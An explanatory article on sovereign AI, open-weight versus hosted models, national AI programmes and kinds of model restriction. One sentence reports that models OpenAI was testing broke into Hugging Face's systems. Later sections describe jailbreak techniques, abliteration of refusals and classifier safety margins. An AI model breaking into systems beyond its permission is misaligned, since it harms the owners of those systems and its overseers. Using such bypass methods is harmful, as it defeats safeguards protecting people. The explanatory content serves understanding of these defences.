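# Sovereign AI and companies' use of foreign open-weight models with fewer restrictions

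## Open-weight and hosted models, and who controls them

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state or an organisation can keep using and governing whatever outsiders decide. Only a few developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, so everyone else has to rely on models built by others. A customer can rent a hosted model, which runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company and is accessed over the internet. Or the customer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on machines the customer chooses. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a European or American company that wants a capable model it can run itself may end up with a foreign one. Some companies have sought out a foreign model because a hosted model refused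 their work or because they feared losing access to it.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program for combining them. The weights determine how the model behaves, as GeekWire explained when OpenAI published two downloadable models in August 2025. Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, lists them in versions of 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes, one byte and half a byte per weight. The smaller versions round the numbers more coarsely, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Even the largest version fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive, and anyone who has the files has a complete copy of the model.

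Training sets the values of a model's weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Later rounds, called post-training, use examples and rewards to make the model follow instructions, write working code and decline some requests. All this takes a lot of hardware. Mistral, a Paris company, trained its Large 4 model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026). Further post-training can change a model considerably. Three more weeks of it raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, from 28% to 41%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

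Inference means running a trained model. The software splits a request into tokens (words or fragments of words), uses the weights to calculate which token should come next, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Answering a request does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from it permanently, but anyone who keeps a copy of the request can use it to train a later model.

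*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a preprint that argues strongly for open weights, describes training as a large, infrequent capital expense and inference as a running cost that recurs billions of times over a model's life. A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia chips, a thousandth of the number that trained it. An organisation that could never afford to train such a model can therefore afford to run one, which makes downloading models practical. Serving thousands of employees at once takes more chips, and bigger models take more memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but the machine still has to store all of them.

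### One request by two routes

Suppose that an employee of an insurance company asks a model to summarise a customer's claim file.

If the model is hosted, the insurer's software sends the whole file over the internet to the provider. The provider can read the file because, in ordinary use, the text must be readable on its machines for the model to process it. Contracts often limit what the provider may keep, but the insurer has to trust the provider to honor those limits. For example, TrustList records that Amazon offers Ergo on its Bedrock cloud service with zero data retention.

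The provider then decides whether to answer. It checks the account, and may also check the country and run the request through a classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline some tasks, and another classifier may block the answer before it reaches the insurer. The insurer can complain about a refusal or reword the request, but it cannot turn off any of these checks.

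The provider also chooses which model a name refers to. The Large 4 that Mistral offered at the end of October had different weights from the Large 4 preview that customers had tried at the start of the month. Most users probably welcomed the change, but an insurer that had spent those weeks checking the preview's summaries for errors would have had to check again. Finally, the provider can end the service. Mistral marked the hosted version of an older model, Large 3, as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directed new users to Large 4. That is an orderly way to retire a model, but a provider's financial trouble or an order from its government can end a service with much less notice.

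If the insurer runs the model itself, its engineers download the weights once, usually from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public library of such files. They load the weights onto the insurer's own servers with software such as SGLang or vLLM, the most popular tools for the job according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The claim file then stays on the company's internal network. If the engineers have blocked outside connections, the model's developer never learns that anyone made the request.

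Nobody outside the company can refuse a request either. The model itself may, because refusal training is part of the weights and comes with the download. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests on average. The insurer decides whether to add any further filters. It can also change how the model answers by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on the company's own material. Otherwise the model stays the same until the insurer replaces it or switches it off. When Mistral deprecated the hosted Large 3, companies that had downloaded it could keep using it, because Mistral (2025) had published those weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

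When the insurer takes over the provider's powers, it also takes over the provider's work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers about the difficulties of open models. Infrastructure and computing costs were cited most often (27%), followed by maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%), while only 17% cited poor performance. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so its evidence that open models are harder to put into use deserves some trust.

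Many customers choose a middle option and rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. ZK Research's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* reports that Amazon added two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to Bedrock. Requests to these models go to Amazon, which can read them, filter them or withdraw the model, while the Chinese developer can do none of this. Unlike with an ordinary hosted model, the customer can take the same weights to another host or run them in-house if Amazon drops the model. A company that "uses a Chinese model" may therefore be keeping its data on its own servers, sending it to an American cloud, or, if it buys access directly from Moonshot, sending it to Moonshot.

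### What "open" includes

Most downloadable models are open-weight rather than open-source, though people often call them all open-source. Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, explains the usual distinction in the lecture *Open Language Models*. An open-weight release consists of trained weights that anyone may download and run. An open-source release adds the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model or study how it was made. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, meets the open-source standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models meet it only partly, because Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all of it.

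The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks developers for an account of their training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account it asks for. Mistral Large 3 is typical. Its licence is among the most permissive, but its entry in the European Open Source AI Index records no information about its training data. A company that holds such weights can run, test and alter the model, but it cannot look up what the developer trained it on, which may be what the company most wants to know about a foreign model.

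The download also comes with a licence, a contract governing its use. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models carry standard permissive licences, which let users modify, sell and redistribute them. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has a custom licence that requires companies selling inference to have a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. The licence of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, requires a security review above $10 billion. Google's terms for its early Gemma models allowed Google to restrict use remotely. Lambert adds that courts have not tested much of this. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, which may be enough to restrain a large company with a legal department, but it gives the developer no technical control over a copy on somebody else's machine.

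### A released copy stays released

Nobody can recall published weights. The developer can take down the download page and change the terms for its next model, but it cannot find, disable or update the copies that others have made. It also cannot keep its safeguards in place. The classifiers it runs around its hosted service are not included in the downloaded files, and the effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy can alter the weights to remove them, whatever their purpose.

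Developers therefore have full control of a model only until they release its weights, and they have begun to delay that release. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It also cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Mistral gave developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities about three weeks to test Large 4 before release. Such tests can find problems that become permanent once the weights are released. British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing its weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (Woodward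 and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Moonshot released the weights that month.

The same permanence attracts buyers. Grogan argues that a government which holds the weights controls the capability without depending on a vendor's policies or solvency, since nobody can withdraw what it already has. This is correct, but it leaves out that downloaded models become outdated. Kimi K3 scored 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the comparison that Stanciuc reproduces. K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed about three months later, scored 63.3% in tests by Amazon (2026). The testers' set-ups differ, but hardly enough to explain a threefold gap. An owner who wants a better model still depends on the developer's willingness to release newer weights.

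Control of a model also depends on chip makers. TechNode reports that Huawei has arranged for K3.1 Pro to run on its Ascend chips, so the model's users do not have to rely on American hardware, whereas Amazon has tuned Ergo for chips it designed.

### Who makes the leading models

The leading proprietary models, which customers can use but not download, are American. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available proprietary model on 3 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models are also among the leading proprietary models.

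Early open-weight models were mostly American and French. The 2023 releases that Lambert lists as key all came from Meta or Mistral. Of the ten he lists from 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Four Chinese families matter most here: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model overall in early December, about three months behind the best hosted models on Raschka's measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, had open weights, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built.

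Buyers who want to avoid Chinese models had better choices at the end of 2026 than at the start. France has Mistral Large 4, which Mistral trained on European infrastructure and markets as a foundation for sovereign AI. The United States has Amazon's Ergo, which customers can rent on Bedrock or download (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). How much performance these buyers give up depends on the test. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 58.6 for the Chinese model K3.1 Pro and 39.4 for Large 4. On AutomationBench-AA, a public test of professional work with an independently run leaderboard, K3.1 Pro scored 73.3, Ergo 70.0, GLM-5.3 62.2 and Large 4 57.8. The second comparison is the safer guide because Amazon picked the tasks in the first, and it puts the best American open-weight model only slightly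 behind the best Chinese one.

### The events of 2026

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which investigated the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models refused the work. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on foreign open-weight models that summer but decided against it. A US House of Representatives report returned to the subject in November.

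## What makes an AI model sovereign

Governments use the word "sovereign" for very different things. Abu Dhabi uses it for a cloud service that Oracle, an American company, runs inside the emirate on American chips. South Korea uses it for a model that Korean companies trained from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the older term "digital sovereignty" has covered everything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for certain suppliers in public purchasing, and that "sovereign AI" is ambiguous in the same way. They instead ask which specific capabilities a state controls, and at what cost.

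### Six things to control

Anyone who uses an AI model depends on chips and data centres, training, weights, inference, data and the law. Outsiders can have power over any of these, but they exercise it in different ways and at different speeds.

Whoever runs inference can stop it within minutes. A chip supplier's power takes longer to have an effect, because installed chips keep running after shipments stop, and the buyer is affected only when it needs more or better ones. The developer that trains a model decides what it learns and whether it will have a successor. Whoever holds the weights decides where the model runs, and whoever controls the data decides who may read the requests and fine-tuning material. The law affects all these kinds of control, because a government can give orders to any company in its jurisdiction, even about machines the company operates abroad.

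*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists talent as a separate form of sovereignty. This addition is sensible because a ministry that owns servers and weights but employs nobody who can operate them will end up renting a service anyway.

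### Domestic origin, data sovereignty and self-sufficiency

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to who controls it. A French company that rents Mistral's hosted model has to accept Mistral's decisions about when to change or retire it. A Brazilian company that downloaded Mistral Large 3 does not, so it has more control over its model than the French company has. But if France and Brazil had a diplomatic dispute, only the Brazilian company would have to worry about getting the next version.

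Data sovereignty is narrower than sovereign AI. It concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and a state can have it without controlling any model. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) also distinguishes it from data localisation, the legal requirement to store data inside the country. A localisation law does not stop a foreign company from managing the storage or reading the data. As the paper uses the term, data sovereignty also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data.

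Self-sufficiency would mean controlling all six things without foreign help, and no country does. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. *The Great AI Game*, a study by the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, contrasts this with oil, which a country can buy from many sellers. Monopolies or near-monopolies control several layers of AI technology, and buyers have no substitute in the near term. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an overview by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, even the United States cannot control every input. Since no country would be sovereign if sovereignty required self-sufficiency, a more useful test is whether an outsider could stop, change or observe a particular use of AI, and how much time the user would have to find a replacement.

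### One score for four pillars

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity, have tried to put sovereignty into a formula. They divide it into four pillars: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M), and norms (N), by which they mean how well the AI reflects local languages, values and priorities. Each pillar gets a value from 0 to 1, and the sovereignty score is a weighted sum:

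S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

The weights add up to 1 and express a government's priorities. Spending raises each pillar with diminishing returns. For computing, C = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is a constant for how well the country turns money into capacity. The first billion therefore raises C more than the second. Control over models has an extra term:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1

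Here x is the money spent on models, and the constant θ measures how much data and computing help each other. A country with plenty of chips but no data to train on, or the reverse, gets nothing from this term. The paper concludes that India, which has been buying processors and collecting language data under separate programmes, should plan the two together, or some of the processors will sit idle.

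As a measure of sovereignty, though, the score can hide a single point of failure. For example, one country might score 0.9 on data, models and norms but have no computing infrastructure of its own, while another scores 0.6 on all four pillars. If both give each pillar a weight of one quarter, the first country's total is 0.675 and the second's is 0.6. The first ranks higher, although it has to run all its AI on rented foreign machines and would lose all of it if the owners withdrew access.

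The θDC term does not fix this, because it disappears when C is zero, while enough direct spending on models can still bring M close to 1. The paper's recommended spending rule can even create the gap. Under that rule, a government funds each pillar until the next unit of money brings the same gain in all four, and spends nothing on a pillar whose first unit brings too little. A poor country with expensive electricity could follow the rule correctly and end up with no computing of its own.

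A deeper problem is that the pillars measure capacity, so money spent on chips raises C by the same amount whether the country has five suppliers or one that a foreign government can order to stop selling. A separate variable for openness (O) accounts for foreign dependence, running from 0 for isolation to 1 for full international integration. More openness brings benefits that gradually level off and a risk that rises in a straight line. The best level, usually somewhere in the middle, is where a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit. That is reasonable advice, but a single number treats ten replaceable foreign suppliers much like one irreplaceable supplier.

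It is better to keep the four values separate than to combine them into one score. Taking the lowest value instead of the weighted sum would expose the gap, because the first country would score 0 and the second 0.6. But almost every country would then score badly because of chips, and the measure would no longer distinguish a country that could keep its hospitals' AI running through a crisis from one that could not. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) takes a similar approach to keeping values separate. For 12 countries and blocs, it rates autonomy (control over AI capabilities) separately from resilience (the ability to sustain them) in energy, computing, chips, data, models and critical minerals.

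### What national programmes have bought

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (first published April 2026) is the fullest record of what governments are doing. It lists projects announced or started since December 2022 outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs material government support, an explicit national purpose and a real investment in infrastructure, models or data. The minimum public contribution is only $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data, so that poorer countries are not left out. Computing projects must be located in the country or region, but a foreign vendor may operate them. A project can therefore qualify without giving its government much control.

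Most projects rely on foreign companies. In April, 69% disclosed at least one foreign partner, and about four-fifths of those involved an American company. By the August update, which covers 184 projects, the share disclosing a foreign partner had fallen to 63%. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies mostly shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

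Even the 37% probably overstates independence. The index counts a company as a partner if the project depends critically on its technology, even without a formal partnership. But the entry for A.X K1, the Korean model trained from scratch, lists only Korean partners, although SK Telecom and its consortium trained it on as many as 1,536 Nvidia processors.

Spending is far more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed spending, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. Outside that group, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they reflect countries' ambitions more than what exists.

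Even the largest programmes depend on other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The European Union aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. The EU will have to import its processors and run them on industrial electricity that costs about twice the American price.

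### Why allies build duplicates

Many of these governments are American allies and would save money by continuing to rent American models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain their behaviour by pointing to the history of satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

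The United States' ability to cut Europe off was enough for this to happen, because no promise of continued access is fully credible when a later government can break it. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI because private firms own the service, and they also answer to shareholders and creditors.

National projects fit this explanation. In February 2026, CNAS reported that many countries were hedging against Washington changing the rules or restricting access. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year because more governments fear that foreign providers may cut them off. The US export order that took two Anthropic models offline cannot have started this trend, because it came in June 2026, the last month of the data.

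Galileo is a closer substitute for GPS than national AI models are for frontier models, because a working navigation system gives correct positions for years, whereas a model falls behind within months. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and CNAS places all of them far behind the frontier. They can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A government that wants a fallback for a hosted AI model can also download an open-weight one, an option Europe did not have with GPS. Downloading costs far less than building a Galileo and gives the government a more capable model than most national programmes can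 train.

### What a state without a frontier developer can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski set out four forms of control that a state can have without training a frontier model.

| Form of control | What the state pays for | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestically controlled machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
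| Data and governance | National control of data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| National models | Fine-tuning of open-weight models for national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | Neglect of local needs by the market |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people able to run and adapt the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

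The costs are the authors' own order-of-magnitude estimates, but frontier training costs far more. A cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual size for frontier training in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and on current trends a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Only the first row protects a state against being cut off. A fine-tuned national model is cheaper and more impressive to announce, but if it runs on a foreign cloud, the cloud company can still switch it off. The state also needs enough hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, so a government that has only stored the weights does not yet have a working fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most of the money governments announce is meant for training models, while most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure come from running them.

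The UK has mostly bought what is in the table. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing, runs a respected testing institute and is waiting for a national open-weight model due in late 2026. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. None of this guarantees continued access to American frontier models. British users lost access to the Anthropic models in June along with everyone else.

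The table also leaves out the environmental impact of running inference domestically. Syed and colleagues modelled a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 processors in several countries. It would emit about 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's electricity grid, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. With evaporative cooling, the same cluster in the UAE would use about 34 million litres of water a year. The calculation uses national averages, but the differences between countries are large enough that even considerable error would not erase them. Renting machines in Sweden would be much cleaner for Bangladesh, but would make it dependent on Sweden.

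### National models built on foreign weights

Most governments that want a national model adapt somebody else's. The CNAS index lists roughly 63 model projects. Developers of 25 have named the model they started from, and 14 of those projects used Meta's Llama. Chinese models hardly appeared before 2025 but now underlie projects in six countries. Singapore, Egypt, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its AlemLLM with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

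If Singapore runs its Qwen-based model on its own machines, it can use and change the model regardless of what Alibaba decides, and Singapore's own law governs the data. But if Alibaba stops publishing weights, Singapore will have to find another base or keep the model it has. Singapore therefore has sovereignty over its use of the model but not over its supply of better ones. A country that builds on Llama is in the same position with Meta, an American company.

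That dependence also returns with every update. Singh and Sengupta warn that a country can gradually lose control of a model as the model's owner trains it further and connects it to outside services. To keep control, a government needs people who test each new version and can reject it.

Kazakhstan's position may be weaker. CNAS says that AlemLLM is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base model, and that 01.AI gave the project direct technical support. Unlike Qwen's published weights, a proprietary model can be used only on the terms the two sides agreed. If Kazakhstan does not have a complete copy and the right to modify it, it is closer to renting its national model than owning it.

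South Korea went furthest toward training its own model instead of adapting a foreign one. The consortium behind A.X K1 spent about 73 days training a model with 519 billion weights on roughly 10 trillion tokens of text, and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The consortium knows what went into the model and can train a successor without using anyone else's weights, though it will probably need more Nvidia processors. Because the weights are public, other countries can also build on a model that is neither American nor Chinese.

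### Chinese weights in Europe and American services abroad

If a German engineering company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers in Stuttgart, the licence from Moonshot, which trained the model, still applies, but neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can stop the servers or see the company's drawings. Woodward and Rogoyski also distinguish between depending on a service that foreigners operate and possessing something that can run under national control. Whether the weights contain hidden faults is a separate question of security, since a company can have complete control of a model that it would be unwise to trust.

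However, few companies own 64 suitable processors, so many will rent them. If the German company rents from an American cloud provider, the American government regains some power over its work, even though the model is Chinese and the data centre is in Germany. If the company rents from a German provider, it will be subject mainly to German law.

The opposite arrangement is an American service in a local data centre. Abu Dhabi's government is spending $3.54 billion on its Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia processors inside the emirate. Deloitte, which helps to run the project, says sensitive government data will not leave Abu Dhabi. That protects the data against some risks, but Oracle still operates the service. American cloud companies sell similar products in Europe. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, an investor research report, points out that these products leave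 the technology, its operation and its updates under American control.

The location of the machines can matter little to whether a customer keeps access to a model. In June 2026, customers who used the two Anthropic models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on the company that supplied the model. Using a data centre in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi would have kept the customer's files in place, but the customer would still have lost the model. In this respect, the Chinese weights in Stuttgart are more sovereign than a hosted American model, even one running nearby.

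Disconnected systems are a partial exception. Microsoft sells products for government networks that have no outside connection. A supplier cannot remotely switch off a model whose weights are inside such a network, but the customer still needs the supplier for updates and must comply with the contract. The US military had a similar arrangement with Anthropic, and it led to a bitter dispute over who controls a model.

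### Anthropic and the Department of War

The United States has more power over frontier AI than any other country, but its military still found that a supplier's terms limited what it could do. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not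 reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. In March the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

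Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that the designation before it had no proper basis. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

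The Department already had most of what a government could want. Claude is an American model, and American law governs its developer. The California court found that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed system, could not see directly how the Department used it and had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Hegseth said that the Department had many other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer nevertheless told the appeals court that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto". Since Anthropic could not have blocked anything, the veto amounted to the right to hold the Department to its contract.

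The lawyer's second, stronger argument was that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about. A buyer that did not train a model cannot rule this out. But the same uncertainty applies to every other supplier, so switching to another company or to downloaded weights would not remove it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

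Downloading weights under a permissive licence would have removed the two contractual prohibitions. It would not have resolved Anthropic's objection that the technology was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because a licence does not affect how often a model makes mistakes. It also might not have helped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests in 2025. That problem did not involve a contract dispute, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work.

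## Kinds of restriction on AI models and how they are measured

The Department of War's contract contained two prohibitions, whereas the model itself refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Removing one of these restrictions would not have removed the other.

A model can be less restricted than another on one subject and more restricted on a different one, so a buyer cannot rank models on a single scale of "fewer restrictions". The Chinese model GLM-5.2 will build attack code of a kind that Anthropic blocks on Claude Fable 5, but Chinese models are more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. Restrictions also differ in who sets them and in what happens to them when a company downloads the weights.

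| Restriction | Who sets it | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer | They come with the weights, but the new owner can train them away |
| Classifiers | Whoever runs the service | They stay behind, and the new owner can add others |
| Tiered release | The developer | It ends once anyone may download the full model |
| Usage policy | The provider, by contract | The licence takes its place |
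| Licence exclusions | The developer | They apply in law, but nothing in the files enforces them |
| Bars by nationality or ownership | A government or the provider | The developer can no longer check who uses the model |
| Political censorship | The state, through the developer | The trained part comes with the weights, and the service's filters do not |

### Refusals and classifiers

A model generalises from the refusals it learned in training to new requests, so refusal is a tendency rather than a fixed rule. A refused request may succeed if the user rewords it, sets it in a story or splits it into steps that look harmless. Such a technique for getting past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

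A classifier is separate from the model, so the provider can retrain it without changing the model and can apply it to only some customers.

Both can produce false refusals, in which a legitimate request fails. Abliteration, one method of removing trained refusals from downloaded weights, edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse.

### Who may use a model, and for what

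In a tiered release, a developer gives different groups of users different versions of a model, or the same version at different times. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai, the developer of GLM, instead announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners had early access to help with the testing, and everyone else could get the model once Z.ai published the weights.

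The usage policy in a hosted model's terms lists what customers may not do. Providers usually enforce it by monitoring their traffic for misuse and closing accounts. A policy can forbid uses that the model would not refuse. A provider that cannot see a customer's traffic, as Anthropic could not see the Department of War's, can rely only on the contract.

Licences for downloadable weights sometimes exclude certain territories. Meta's terms for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, grant no rights to people domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there, although they may use products that others build on the model. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B, a Chinese model from the same year, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Such a clause can rule out a model for a European company that wants to run its own,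 regardless of what the model refuses to do.

Other licences prohibit certain uses. Mistral released the weights of Large 2 in 2024 for research and non-commercial use only, so companies had to buy a separate licence for commercial use. Second-hand accounts of licence terms can also conflict. Lambert describes a licence for GLM-5.3 that requires a security review of very large companies, whereas *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls it an MIT licence, a standard text with no such condition. A large company would therefore need to check the licence file that comes with the weights.

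Restrictions based on nationality or ownership apply regardless of where users are or what they ask. The US order of June 2026, for example, covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Ownership is somewhat easier to check than nationality because companies leave records of it. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer its products. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access to Claude, while a locally owned company there could still send it the same requests.

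### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the clearest published account of how a provider restricts one model in two different ways. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both products use the same underlying model, but with different restrictions. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

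Fable 5's classifiers block clearly harmful security requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities in a program, which could come from an attacker or from someone who wants to repair it. Anthropic deliberately has them block some requests that it considers probably harmless as well. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Many of the refusals that annoy users therefore result from policy, and a more accurate classifier would remove only some of them.

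The classifiers block some safe requests as a margin, because classifiers make mistakes and users look for ways round them. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. If the classifiers blocked only harmful requests, even a narrow jailbreak would expose something harmful. With a wide margin, it usually unlocks an answer that was safe to give anyway. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat this design. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

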